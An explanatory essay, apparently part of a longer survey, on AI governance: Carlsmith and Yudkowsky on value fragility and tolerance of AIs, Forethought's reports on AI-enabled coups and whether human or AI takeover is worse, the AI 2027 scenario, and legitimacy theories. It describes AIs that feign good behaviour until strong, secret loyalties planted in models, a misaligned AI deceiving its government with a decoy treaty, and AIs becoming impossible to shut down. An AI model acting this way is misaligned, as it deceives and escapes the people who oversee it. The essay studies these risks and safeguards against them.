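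Carlsmith applies the same test to Coherent Extrapolated Volition, Yudkowsky's plan for an AI guided by humanity's considered wishes. Yudkowsky thought its programmers should include everyone's wishes, not just their own, for reasons such as fairness and not being a jerk. Carlsmith argues that these reasons would plausibly also apply to AIs that deserved moral concern and already shared the world with us. If the programmers excluded such AIs for having different values, they could exclude many humans on the same grounds.

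Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, objected in the comments that people could hand over part of the universe later, if long reflection showed this was right, but might be unable to take it back. Carlsmith replied that the programmers could say the same about sharing power with the rest of humanity. Dai saw two differences. Other people would distrust programmers who kept all the power, which would make conflict more likely, and small groups have a poor record of solving moral questions alone. Humanity as a whole has made progress in philosophy, but he saw no similar evidence for AIs.

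Dai's best point is that including all humans mostly avoids taking power from people who already have it, whereas Carlsmith would give AIs power they lack. This is a reason to be cautious about large, permanent gifts of power, but it doesn't justify excluding AIs forever. The argument would also be weaker if AIs already owned property and had real influence.

### Is tolerance safe?

Seth Herd, who also defended rule by a single human, asked whether AIs would be tolerant in return, since they might respect other people's gardens only until they were strong enough to take them. Carlsmith avoids this problem by stipulating in his example that the paperclip-lovers will never turn on anyone. In reality, peaceful AIs and patient traitors would behave alike while they were weak. If one AI in ten is a traitor, and every AI behaves perfectly for twenty years because it has to, any given AI still has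 a one in ten chance of being a traitor. Carlsmith accepts that a liberal society needs force to defend itself. His example describes how to treat AIs that people have good reason to trust, but identifying them is a separate and largely technical problem.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, listed reasons why boundaries might not last, without committing himself to them. An AI that cares only about results can follow rules while that is useful and break them when nobody can punish it, so it may outcompete an AI that respects rules for their own sake. Attack may become much easier than defence. Humans need allies, which gives them a reason to be decent, but an AI could make more copies of itself instead. Byrnes also questioned how two AIs could trust each other. Shulman replied that they could build a third AI together, designed to enforce their agreement, and gradually hand over their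 resources to it. This might keep the peace between AIs, but humans would benefit only if they could check the third AI's design and had something to bargain with.

Other readers doubted that boundaries are clear enough. Parents may tell children what to eat, send them to school and have them vaccinated, but may not abuse them, and people usually tell these apart by the harm done. Someone could also create huge numbers of simple minds and claim protection for each. Another reader asked how voluntary the paperclip-lovers' trades were if everyone could see where they led and most people objected. The villagers who sold their fields one by one faced a similar problem, which suggests that Carlsmith's society could limit how much any group may own without abandoning liberalism. He leaves room for this, since he treats the right rules for property and taxation as unsettled.

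The choice of paperclips as the example also affects the verdict. A reader called oligo suspected that paperclip-loving humans seem harmless because they are human. They would have friends, quarrel over the best brands and split into sects, and their great-grandchildren might lose interest. Clippy would do none of this, so the example makes the loss of the future look less serious than it would be with a real Clippy. A reader called Slimepriestess made the opposite complaint, that people chose paperclips because paperclips are dull. An AI devoted to strange music might create much that humans could admire without understanding it. Both criticisms show that the worry about steering the future depends on what the AIs value, and "different from us" is too vague to settle it.

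### AIs that feel nothing

Carlsmith is unusually open to tolerating machines that have no feelings, an idea most people would find absurd. He doubts that present concepts of consciousness are clear enough to carry so much moral weight. Aliens might examine human brains, fail to find a feature they considered essential, and conclude that humans didn't count. We would want them to be more careful, which is a reason for us to be careful too. He also observes that toleration exists partly to let different agents cooperate, and an agent can keep or break agreements whether or not it feels anything.

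A reader called Paradiddle thought this conflated several claims, including that we should treat AIs well because they might be conscious and that they would deserve good treatment even if they certainly were not. Paradiddle found the first claim reasonable but could not see how a being with no experiences could matter for its own sake.

Carlsmith's point about cooperation avoids part of this dispute because, like Salib and Goldstein's case for AI rights, it does not require that the AI matter for its own sake. But it is only a reason to keep the peace with an unfeeling AI, not to give it the galaxies, because if the AI filled them with copies of itself, nobody would be there to enjoy them.

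Carlsmith concedes that every law and property right could survive in a world without love, joy or even consciousness. He therefore thinks that people who care about those things need enough power to preserve them, as well as good manners towards those who don't. In the paperclip example, the 1% of wealth left to everyone else might be enough if their ownership of it did not depend on the goodwill of the group that held the other 99%.

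## Does the case against an AI ruler also count against human rulers?

Yudkowsky's case for keeping AIs with their own values out of power rests on value fragility, the idea that a small error in values would ruin the future. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith argues that the same reasoning could also rule out human rulers. Humans differ in what they value too, so if values are that fragile, hardly anyone could safely let another person control the future.

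### How small differences become large ones

Yudkowsky thinks that human value has several parts, and that losing just one could leave the future worthless. Besides the dislike of boredom, these parts include contact with reality, without which everyone might spend eternity in machines that supply pleasant illusions. A future without consciousness might be full of intelligent activity that nobody experienced. He expects subtler errors to do great damage too. If a 1,000-byte file exactly described worthwhile happiness, he writes, an AI working from a slightly altered copy would produce much less value.

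Carlsmith notes an objection by the AI researcher Katja Grace that Yudkowsky's examples are rather specific kinds of "slightly different". Deleting boredom altogether is a drastic change, but someone who got bored 5% less often than other people might run the future perfectly well.

The closest thing to a formal argument that Carlsmith has found is extremal Goodhart, a version of the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it (Goodhart's law). In the extremal version, two ways of scoring options agree on the options people normally encounter, but may disagree across the much larger range that a much more powerful search covers. In the worst case, the option that scores highest on one scale is no better on the other than an option picked at random.

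For example, suppose Ana wants people to enjoy their lives. Ben wants that too, but he multiplies enjoyment by the share of it that comes from real people and events.

| Option | Enjoyment (Ana's score) | Share that is real | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner with friends | 8 | 100% | 8 |
| Walk in the hills | 6 | 100% | 6 |
| Film at home | 4 | 90% | 3.6 |
| Perfect simulation | 1,000 | 0% | 0 |

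Ana and Ben could plan their weekends together for years without disagreeing. When the simulation becomes available, it is by far Ana's favourite option and Ben's least favourite. They could not have learned this from their earlier choices, because none of the options was both intensely pleasant and completely unreal.

The result depends on Ben multiplying his scores. If he instead added a score for reality, worth up to 10 points, he would give dinner 18 and the simulation 1,000, and would choose the simulation too. Value is most fragile when its parts multiply, because a zero in any one of them makes the total zero. Yudkowsky's examples assume something like this multiplication. Carlsmith does not consider the argument airtight, and says its defenders need to explain much more about when and why the agreement breaks down.

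### Applying the test to people

Nothing in the argument so far mentions machines. Carlsmith's extension of it to people has four steps:

1. If a very powerful agent optimised the future for slightly wrong values, the result would contain almost nothing of worth.
2. Unless people actively prevent it, some agent will optimise the future that hard.
3. Any two people's values differ at least slightly, even after careful thought.
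4. So, by your standards, a future under almost anyone else's control would contain almost nothing of worth.

Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with endlessly repeated bliss or life in an experience machine. Yudkowsky describes both futures as worthless, so if the friends still held these views after reflection, they would be little better than paperclip-makers from his point of view.

The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, compares moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. The Red and Green Lines share a route from Balboa Park to West Oakland, then split toward Richmond and Warm Springs. Nearly all moral systems approve of charity and condemn stealing from the poor, because people developed them to fit the same familiar cases, but they can disagree about unfamiliar ones. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians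 mainly want to end suffering. They may have similar educations and support the same hospitals, but with unlimited power, the first group would fill the universe with bliss and the second might prefer to empty it.

Many people also care most about themselves and their families. If Bob and Sally each want good things mainly for themselves, either might be badly off under the other's rule.

People who followed this reasoning to the end would trust nobody but themselves, and perhaps not even their future selves, whose values might change after a book or a love affair. Carlsmith calls this "deeper atheism". He thinks several of Yudkowsky's assumptions lead towards it, though he does not attribute it to Yudkowsky or hold it himself.

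People who expect AI to kill everyone find the question "aligned with whom?" exasperating. If an uncontrolled AI killed everyone, it would make no difference whose values its builders had intended it to serve. Carlsmith agrees that the question can be divisive and could encourage an AI race. But it becomes urgent as soon as someone learns to control an AI capable of killing everyone.

### Ways to stop the slide

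One could deny the third step by expecting people to agree once they have thought long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Yudkowsky himself gives a reason to doubt it. He says reality "hits back" against false beliefs, because they lead to failed predictions, but does not correct a mind's goals in this way. Soares similarly expects the first AIs to be messy bundles of drives, whose final goals will depend on how they happen to resolve their inner conflicts. Carlsmith observes that this fairly describes people too. Two humans start out more alike than a human and an AI do, but nobody has shown how alike they must be to end up agreeing.

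Human rulers might be safer if their selfish desires eventually ran out, but developers could then try to build AIs whose desires ran out too.

The danger would also be smaller if nobody optimised so hard. Ana is no danger to Ben while she can only choose between dinners and walks. Likewise, an AI that accepted correction and did not try to take control (a property called corrigibility) would not need perfect values. Yudkowsky demands perfection of a "Sovereign", an AI that people could safely let remake all the galaxies even though they could not stop it. Carlsmith doubts that any particular human would meet that standard either.

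He would rather ask about the balance of power than about who would make a good dictator. People have lived together peacefully without all wanting exactly the same things. They share some norms, but they also rely on courts, elections and rivals, so they rarely have to find out what their neighbours would do with total power.

An example shows the advantage of dividing the world. Suppose the best possible simulated world is worth 1,000 to Ana and nothing to Ben, and the best possible real one is worth 50 to each of them. If Ana rules, she gets 1,000 and Ben gets 0. If Ben rules, both get 50. If they divide the world equally, Ana gets 525 and Ben gets 25, so each gets at least half of the most they could get. They don't have to agree about simulations, but each must be strong enough to keep their half.

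Carlsmith does not find this very comforting because of that last condition. AI could destroy existing balances of power, and a world divided among AIs that wanted paperclips, staples and drawing pins would be balanced but still awful for people.

One reader thought people could be too afraid of losing their share of power. Every birth adds someone with different values and reduces everyone else's share, but few of us would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people instead of eight billion. The reader doubted that adding AIs of roughly human ability would be worse, unless they were warlike or formed a coalition against humans. This is a good answer to the idea that any powerful stranger is a threat, but it does not apply to a stranger that can overrule everybody.

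Carlsmith's argument can also be used to question the case against an AI ruler. He believes that a great many humans, if they ruled the universe, would make it far better than one full of paperclips. If he is right, small differences in values are not always fatal, so anyone who uses value fragility against AIs has to explain why an AI's differences would be fatal, and not just say that its values would be slightly wrong. There may be a good explanation, since an AI's values could be much further from Ana's than Ben's are.

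### An older suspicion of power

In *When "yang" goes wrong* (2024), Carlsmith approaches the same problem through political history. He uses "yang" to mean active control and "yin" to mean a willingness to let things be. His example of yang is *Meditations on Moloch*, an essay in which Alexander worries, as Bostrom does, that competition will destroy what people value. Alexander proposes putting "a Gardener over the entire universe" to protect human values, but admits that with central control "you risk Stalin". Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky's pivotal act carries a similar risk, since anyone able to burn all the world's GPUs could also do many other things.

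He traces this willingness to a simplified picture in which every agent consists of a set of values and an amount of power. In that picture, power is neutral, and the only thing wrong with an AI that seizes the galaxies is its values. Yudkowsky has said that he wants to "eat the galaxies" himself, to fill them with conscious beings who look around in wonder. Critics who call an AI voracious for wanting all the universe's resources may therefore be condemning their own ambitions.

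Much of Western political thought treats power "with a serious dose of suspicion". If Bob is trying to take over the town, his neighbours consider more than whether his aims resemble theirs. They know that people enjoy power and status for their own sake, and that past oppressors often claimed to be doing good. Individual rights and checks and balances grew partly out of such experience, as did Lord Acton's warning about absolute power.

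Advanced technology could weaken one common reason for letting someone else rule. Today, someone might step aside for Abraham Lincoln because he would make a wiser president. If both could become superintelligent, neither would have the advantage in wisdom, and each might trust their own values more than the other's.

Carlsmith does not equate every wish for influence with tyranny. Accepting power that comes legitimately and at no moral cost is very different from trying to become a dictator. The suspicion of those who seek power also comes entirely from human history, and an AI might not enjoy status or humiliate its enemies. But checks on power protect people from honest mistakes as well as from bad motives, and that reason for having them applies to AIs too.

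### Coups without a crowd

Those checks work partly because rulers need other people. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this need if it became better than top human experts at tasks such as weapons design and hacking. A small group, or even one person, might then seize power in an established democracy. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but coups are rare in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be. Plotters today need officers, officials and workers, who may refuse orders, go on strike or warn the press. If robots and AIs did those jobs, plotters would no longer need these people, and a new ruler could later replace even the allies who had helped.

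One of the three risk factors the report identifies is that AIs may be openly loyal to a single leader. A president might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots obey presidential orders. In a crisis, the army might deploy them before anyone had decided how they should respond to an illegal order.

A chief executive could also order a company's AI researchers to make the next generation of AIs secretly loyal to him or her personally. Those AIs could pass the loyalty on to their successors, and eventually to the systems that control army drones. The original order might be legal, in which case an AI that refused only illegal orders would carry it out.

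The third risk factor is exclusive access. A few executives or officials might be the only people able to use the best AIs for hacking, weapons design and political strategy. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. If AI progress became much faster, a lead of a few months could be an enormous advantage.

None of this requires alignment to fail, since an AI can be aligned with a would-be dictator. If alignment had failed unnoticed, the dictator might win and then lose power to the AIs. A forum post introducing the report *AI-enabled coups* describes the danger as comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected. According to the post, the best route to ruling the world might begin with a coup in the United States, or whichever country led in AI.

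Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AIs to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone plant secret loyalties. They also want independent auditors to check the models, training data and code for hidden loyalties, and security that holds even against senior executives. Several groups would have access to powerful AIs, though not everyone should have access to AIs that design weapons. Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure that no one person could command enough of it to stage a coup.

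Suppose each supplier has a 10% chance of selling systems with a secret loyalty to the same plotter. An army with one supplier then has a 10% chance of being compromised. If it has three independent suppliers and a coup requires systems from at least two, the chance is 2.8%. But if all three suppliers design their robots with the same company's AI, the chance could be 10% again. The report therefore recommends using AI from several developers as well.

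A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. According to the report, however, some would be hard for one person to remove, and many people would seize power only if they came across an easy opportunity. Nobody yet knows who will be in a position to seize power, so even powerful people have reason to support the safeguards. That reason will weaken as the likely winner becomes clearer, so it makes sense to adopt the safeguards early. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* adds that companies may be unable to detect abuses by governments, because government contracts often forbid the companies to keep any data.

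Safeguards against coups can also conflict with safeguards against AI takeover. Merging all AI development into one national project might end a dangerous race and improve security, but it would also give a few people control of the best systems. Suppose the merger would cut the chance of an AI takeover from 20% to 10% and raise the chance of a human takeover from 5% to 20%. If both outcomes were equally bad, the total risk would rise from 25% to 30%. If a human takeover were only half as bad, the weighted risk would fall from 22.5% to 20%. A government therefore can't judge the merger without comparing how bad the two kinds of takeover would be.

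### Which takeover would be worse?

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note, Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

Davidson first compares the average human with the average AI. Evolution rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it, and everyday life often still does. Developers can monitor an AI throughout its training and reward it for being honest and kind. He thinks the AIs of early 2025 already met human moral standards better than most humans did.

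But the comparison has to be between the humans and AIs that would seize the world, because average ones do not. Davidson is less certain about AIs' values than about people's, which makes the worst cases more important. For example, suppose 80% of possible AIs score 80 for the quality of their values and 20% score −20, while 80% of humans score 55 and 20% score 30. The AIs average 60 and the humans 50. If only the worst fifth of each group would seize power, the humans who did so would score 30 and the AIs −20.

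Davidson thinks this example's assumption is too simple, because whether an agent seizes power depends more on its respect for law and other people's freedom than on its long-term aims. Developers might give an AI kind aims but fail to stop it from pursuing them by force, so a takeover would show that the AI lacked restraint but would be only moderate evidence that its aims were bad. He also doubts that AIs will want anything completely alien, since they seem to learn many of the same concepts as people.

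People who try to seize power could be worse than the average person. If 5% of people strongly show the "dark triad" traits of narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy, and they are 20 times as likely as others to attempt a takeover, they will make up about half of those who try. Humans may also be sadistic or vengeful, and Davidson thinks a human ruler would be more likely than a superintelligent AI to make a catastrophic mistake. But like Herd, he acknowledges that a secure ruler would have less reason to mistreat people and could ask an AI for advice.

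He also raises a serious problem for his own view. Future AIs may get most of their training from automated tasks that reward speed and success and put much less emphasis on kindness. These AIs might end up caring about tidy code and efficient use of resources, and they might waste much of the future if they took over.

Commenters on the online forum LessWrong debated the argument in *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thought Davidson was right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard. Another reader argued that an AI clever enough to take over would behave well in training whatever its goals were, and might betray people later. A third compared the friendly chatbot to a character that the underlying AI plays. A defender of the argument replied that if an AI plays the same role in every relevant situation, that role is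 its identity. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody has observed how an AI behaves after taking over the world.

Experiments on whether AI models cooperate give mixed results. A reader of the first version of *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* collected several that used older models. In one, GPT-3.5 cooperated in about 65% of prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37% for human players. In another, successive generations of agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to cooperate, while those based on GPT-4o ended up betraying one another. The models had nothing to gain or lose, so these games are weak evidence about how they would use real power.

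The main argument that an AI ruler would be worse than a human one was the risk of extinction. Hardly any competent human wants everyone dead, but an AI with unintended goals might kill everyone as a side effect. One reader answered that no human has ever had enough power to test this. Hitler protected his inner circle partly because he needed people's cooperation, and a dictator might have little use for people if more obedient or charming AIs could replace them. Others replied that dictators want love, admiration or fear from real people, and that humanity might one day recover from even a terrible regime but not from extinction.

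Hubinger's point can reverse the result. In an example with 1,000 worlds, alignment is easy in half and hard in half. AI takes over in 5% of the easy worlds and 50% of the hard ones, so 25 of the 275 takeovers happen in easy worlds. On a scale where 1 is the best possible future, if an AI takeover scores 0.6 in an easy world and 0.02 in a hard one, AI takeovers average about 0.07. A human takeover that scored 0.3 would be much better. But if one human ruler in twenty caused enough suffering to score −5 and the rest still scored 0.3, human takeovers would average only 0.035.

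These values are invented, but they show which disagreements matter most. Davidson's conclusion is plausible if an AI takeover could easily happen even when training has given the AI good aims, or if cruelty outweighs the other factors. It is much less plausible if AIs take over mainly because training has failed. His argument gives no reason to welcome either kind of takeover, and people who want to prevent both can support many of the same measures, such as strong security and audits for hidden goals.

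### A committee with an aligned AI

The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) can serve as a test of whether solving alignment would settle the moral question. In its "slowdown" ending, the technical work succeeds. OpenBrain, the leading American company, suspects its best AI is working against it. A joint committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers then find proof, shut the AI down and build safer ones. By April 2028 they have an aligned superintelligence, Safer-4.

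The President has meanwhile merged OpenBrain's American competitors into the project, and the committee now includes five to ten executives and five to ten officials, among them the President. The AIs obey a document called the Spec, which nobody may change without the full committee's approval. Some members have already fantasised about taking over the world. All members can read the records of one another's conversations with the AIs, so none can secretly get superhuman help in plotting against the rest.

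These are useful checks on the members, but nobody outside has comparable power over the committee. The committee discusses whether the AIs should serve everyone equally, and whether "everyone" means all humans or only Americans, but mostly avoids answering. Before the 2028 election, it gives both main parties equal access to AI advice, partly on principle and partly because a member might otherwise tell the public. When voters ask who controls the AIs, the Vice President vaguely describes the committee as a group of experts. His opponent wants Congress in charge, but he says Congress would be too slow.

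Safer-4 also negotiates secretly with China's misaligned AI, and they agree to divide the resources of space. The Chinese AI tells its government only about a decoy peace treaty. Safer-4 reports the whole deal accurately to the White House, as an aligned AI should, but the public in both countries learns only about the decoy. In 2030, the two AIs help overthrow the Chinese government in a bloodless coup that leads to elections. Most people become rich and safe under a world government that the United States plainly controls.

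At the end, Kokotajlo and colleagues describe two ways the story could continue. In one, members who favour democracy alert Congress, the committee splits, and control of the AIs passes to Congress and perhaps eventually to the public. In the other, ambitious members remove their opponents and make their power permanent, possibly while still holding elections that the AIs manipulate. Safer-4 is equally well aligned in both. The outcome depends on the consciences, fears and rivalries of ten to twenty people, whom most of the world had no part in choosing.

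Solving alignment therefore does not settle who should rule. It prevents one disaster but makes that question much more important, because an obedient superintelligence would carry out a bad ruler's orders as well as a good one's. Kokotajlo and colleagues say the ending is a forecast and not a recommendation. Alexander, who helped write the scenario, has since summed up its two endings as "oligarchy or extinction" in *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

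That post introduces the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that does recommend a course of action. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, while closely guarded AIs at the level of top human experts work on alignment. Once people are very sure that the AIs are fully aligned, Alexander writes, they give the AIs the final say over dangers such as nuclear weapons. Human governments still make everyday policy, but the AIs refuse to help any leader who attempts a coup.

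The plan takes seriously the possibility that humans will be more dangerous rulers than AI. But an AI able to refuse an illegal order could also refuse a legal one, so people would need to agree beforehand on whose orders and which laws it should obey.

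## What would make a single dominant power legitimate?

An AI, committee, company or country that could overrule a president would need some right to do so. A ruler is legitimate if it has a right to rule, which is different from being strong enough to make people obey. Political philosophers disagree about whether that right depends on how well people fare, on how the ruler gained and keeps its power, or on whether people are at the ruler's mercy.

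### Results, procedure and non-domination

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave a careful version of the results standard in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Roughly, an authority is legitimate if following its directives would help people act on the reasons they already have better than using their own judgement would. Someone who takes the dose a pharmacist recommends usually does better than someone who guesses. Raz made an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Many people would include the choice of a spouse, and some would add the choice of a government.

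The procedural standard requires consent, representation and accountability. People should agree to the ruler or have a fair share in choosing it, and they should be able to question and replace it. By this standard, an elected government that mismanages the economy still has a right to rule, while a general who seized power does not, even if the economy booms.

The third standard is non-domination, which the philosopher Philip Pettit defended in *Republicanism* (1997). On this view, a person is unfree when someone else could interfere with them at will, even if that never happens. A slave with a kind master may never be beaten, but still has to keep the master happy. Pettit accepts that states must tax and police people. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he argues that they can do this without dominating anyone if citizens share equally in controlling the state and their control does not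 depend on the state's willingness to accept it.

### A good ruler nobody chose

Suppose a superintelligence governs the world well. Nobody is poor, the courts are fair and there are no wars. But no one chose this ruler, and no one can remove it.

A ruler whose results so far are excellent could still fail later. If there is a 0.1% chance each year that the ruler's aims will go permanently wrong, the ruler has about a 90% chance of still governing well after a century and only a 37% chance after a thousand years. If people could always replace a failed ruler within ten years, they would spend only about 1% of the time under bad government. So even someone who cares only about results has a reason to want a ruler that people can remove, unless people would often remove good rulers by mistake.

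By the procedural standard, the superintelligence has no right to rule. Even a referendum in which 95% of people voted for it would be more like an opinion poll than an election if the superintelligence would stay in power whatever the result.

The dominant AI also fails Pettit's standard, because everyone's freedom depends on its future goals. A defender could answer that a human master may have a change of mood, but designers might fix an AI's goals so firmly that it would never try to hurt anyone. This is a good answer if people chose the goals together and can check that those goals are still in place, since the AI would then be more like a constitution than a master. If nobody can check, people have to trust the AI without knowing what its goals are.

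Thomas Simpson objected in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that Pettit asks for too much, because any group strong enough to protect people from domination, such as an army, could also dominate them. But a human army can turn on the public only if thousands of people go along, and each can refuse, whereas a single superintelligence could do it by its own decision alone. Non-domination may therefore be more useful for comparing governments than for dividing them into free and unfree.

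### An AI guided by everyone's considered wishes

Yudkowsky's 2004 essay introducing Coherent Extrapolated Volition proposed an AI guided by humanity's considered wishes. He imagined Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is actually in box B. Someone who knows this and wants to help Fred will give him box B. The AI would apply the same reasoning to all of humanity, acting where people's better-informed wishes agreed and holding back where they conflicted. It would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.

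Yudkowsky thought the plan's neutrality would give altruists no reason to fight over whose AI was built. Suppose two teams each value a future based on their own principles at 100 and one based on the other team's at 20. Each team gains 80 by winning rather than losing, so both have a reason to hurry and neglect safety. If both planned to build the same neutral AI and valued the result at 70, neither would care which team finished first. Both would also prefer this to an even race, which is worth an average of 60 to each.

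This works only if the teams agree on what neutral means. Someone has to decide how much extra knowledge to imagine people having, how to weigh a strong wish against many weak ones, and whether to include animals or AIs. A religious team might expect better-informed people to lose their faith, and so see the neutral AI as an opponent. The teams would also have to trust each other to build the neutral AI as promised. That would be very hard to verify because, as a reader of *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* pointed out, developers grow today's AIs instead of constructing them, and even the AIs cannot interpret their own workings.

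The plan aims at good results, and it resembles representation because everyone's wishes count, but nobody has actually agreed to anything. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the same objection to theories that base justice on an imaginary agreement, writing that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". If Fred hears about the diamond and still says he wants box A, a friend should give it to him. An AI that trusted its own model of Fred more than his answer would treat him like a child.

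Yudkowsky tried to leave room for humanity to govern itself. He proposed that the AI should write its own replacement, or do very little, if people would want that. He also discussed a "last judge" who could veto the predicted outcome but not change it. However, the programmers would appoint the judge, and once the AI was running, only its own goals would keep it to the plan. By 2022, in *AGI Ruin*, he no longer thought anyone could get such an AI right on the first attempt.

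### Majority votes and shared laws

Yudkowsky's line of retreat, a constitutional order of emulated humans under majority control, does much better on procedure, since people would choose and could replace their rulers. But a permanent majority could still dominate everyone else. If 60% of voters belong to one faith and always vote together, the other 40% can vote in every election without ever affecting a result. Pettit therefore wants citizens to be able to challenge decisions in courts and other independent bodies, as well as vote.

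If voters can copy themselves, a small group can make itself a majority. A group with 1% of the votes that doubles its numbers every year will have a majority within seven years if the number of other voters stays constant. The founders could give each original person one vote to divide among all their copies, or limit copying. Either rule has to be in place before the copying starts, because afterwards the copies can vote against it.

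Hanson thought people should worry less about who controls the future and more about its laws. In his 2009 post *Prefer Law To Values*, he asked readers to imagine having to move to another country. They would look for a place where they could find work, buy what they liked and not worry about robbery or murder, and few would choose by studying surveys of its people's values. Once AIs far surpass humans, he argued, people will be like retirees choosing where to live, and will need AIs to respect their property more than to share their values.

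Hanson's proposal does not need a founder, since AIs could keep and extend existing laws. It would protect people best if AIs relied on the same laws to keep the peace among themselves, because an AI that wanted to seize human property would also weaken the protection of its own. But powerful groups have often applied one law to themselves and another to outsiders. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the US Supreme Court held that Native Americans could occupy their land but could not sell it to private buyers. Settlers kept enforcing contracts among themselves while taking the land. Humans would need some way to insist that the same law applied to them, but in Hanson's world they might have little influence over the AIs that made and enforced it.

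### Shares in the company that builds AGI

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes a model that relies on existing property law. One or more companies would develop AGI, and people and governments around the world could buy their shares. The host country, probably the United States, would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. Bostrom thinks rivals with a stake in the profits would have less reason to race or to sabotage the project. In a preamble, he calls the model "basically the status quo" and writes that he does not hold it with very high conviction.

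Bostrom defends the fairness of his model by comparing it with an American government project. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population, so the project would exclude the other 95.8%. The Gini coefficient measures this inequality, from 0 if everyone has the same amount to nearly 1 if one person has everything. If a fraction f of people share something equally and the rest have none, the coefficient is 1 − f, or about 0.96 for the American project. Bostrom estimates that it is 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership, so his model would be somewhat less unequal.

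That comparison is fair for profits but doubtful for control. Bostrom suggests that shares might carry one, ten or 1,000 votes each, and that founders and other key parties could receive the 1,000-vote shares. If 1% of the shares carried 1,000 votes each and the rest carried one, the holders of that 1% would have about 91% of the votes. Bostrom would like voting power to be spread widely, but nothing in the model guarantees it. People with no savings would have no shares, although he points out that governments and charities could buy some for them, and that people without savings would probably have no more influence under the realistic alternatives.

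The model is strongest where it gives several groups the ability to stop one another. The company and the host government would each have real power. To discourage the government from seizing the company, foreign countries could hold cryptographic keys and send the regular signals that its data centres would need to keep running. If there were nine such countries and the centres needed four signals, six countries would have to stay silent to shut them down. This is a small step towards non-domination for the countries with keys, but it gives nothing directly to anyone else.

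Bostrom also concedes that regulation may be too slow during a fast takeoff. He compares this to a military campaign, where commanders have to use their own judgement, and expects the outcome to depend more on the values and competence of whoever holds the key positions. His model covers who may own the company that builds a dominant AI. He intends it only for the period before full superintelligence, so it doesn't address who may rule afterwards.

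### An international project

Governments could instead build AGI together. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases its proposal on Intelsat, the organisation that countries set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build the AI, and all members would agree to stop training the most advanced models outside the project.

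Votes would be proportional to ownership. The United States would have 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Countries in good standing would share 10%, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. The United States could therefore decide ordinary questions alone. Major ones, such as which values to give the AI and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

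These rules limit the United States, but they give most countries very little power. The nine founders would have 67% of the votes, just over two-thirds, so together they could choose the AI's values without any votes from the countries where about nine-tenths of humanity live. The limits on the United States might also be weaker than they look, because companies could buy shares but not votes. If companies bought the whole 23% and the rules counted only shares with votes, the United States would have 67.5%, and the only remaining limit on it would be the need for five other founders.

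Forethought admits that the founding group would be unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks it may be the only feasible alternative to one country deciding everything. Countries that stopped training advanced models would get cheap access to AI, some of the project's shares, and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade. A poor country might have no real choice but to accept, so its signature would be weak evidence of consent.

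The treaty would be temporary, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat is a somewhat encouraging precedent, because the United States began with about 61% of its votes in 1964 and that share fell as other countries joined and a permanent agreement replaced the first one. But a superintelligence might enable the United States to ignore its partners, which Intelsat's satellites did not. Forethought therefore proposes dividing the encrypted model among the nine founders, so that using it would require six of them to agree, and giving all nine access to switches that could shut down the data centres.

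A project under the United Nations would represent more people than one run by a smaller group. Forethought considers a UN project less feasible, more likely to stall in the Security Council and more generous to authoritarian governments. Bostrom adds that a project with staff from nearly 200 countries would struggle to keep secrets. These are reasons to expect better results from a smaller group, but they do not give that group a right to decide for everyone else.

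### What enforces the rules

A court order to free a prisoner takes effect only if someone unlocks the cell. If AIs replace guards, officials and soldiers, the order will depend on the AIs obeying it. This dependence on AIs also makes coups easier. *liberty by design up to speed version* warns that better laws alone would not control a government powered by superintelligence, and calls for stronger oversight and enforcement that use AI. For example, a parliament could use its own AIs, preferably from a different developer, to inspect the government's.

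Majority rule has the same problem. If a superintelligence obeys elections only because its designers trained it to, voters have power as long as the training holds. That is better than having no vote, but the voters' control still depends on the AI's willingness to accept it, which Pettit's standard rules out.

A switch that cuts off the electricity works without the AI's cooperation, provided that the AI has not copied itself elsewhere or taken over the guards. But if the same data centres ran the hospitals, the power grid and food deliveries, governments that shut them down would endanger their own citizens. An AI could therefore become impossible to remove without resisting anyone, just by being useful for long enough. Another reader of *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* makes a similar point about human institutions. People must keep them if they might want to take power back,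 but the institutions could still decay from disuse.

Being able to undo a decision costs money. A country would have to keep training people and maintaining separate systems that could manage without the central AI, much as hospitals keep backup generators. This spending would look wasteful as long as the AI governed well, so competition and budget cuts would tend to eliminate it.

### The dispute of November 2026

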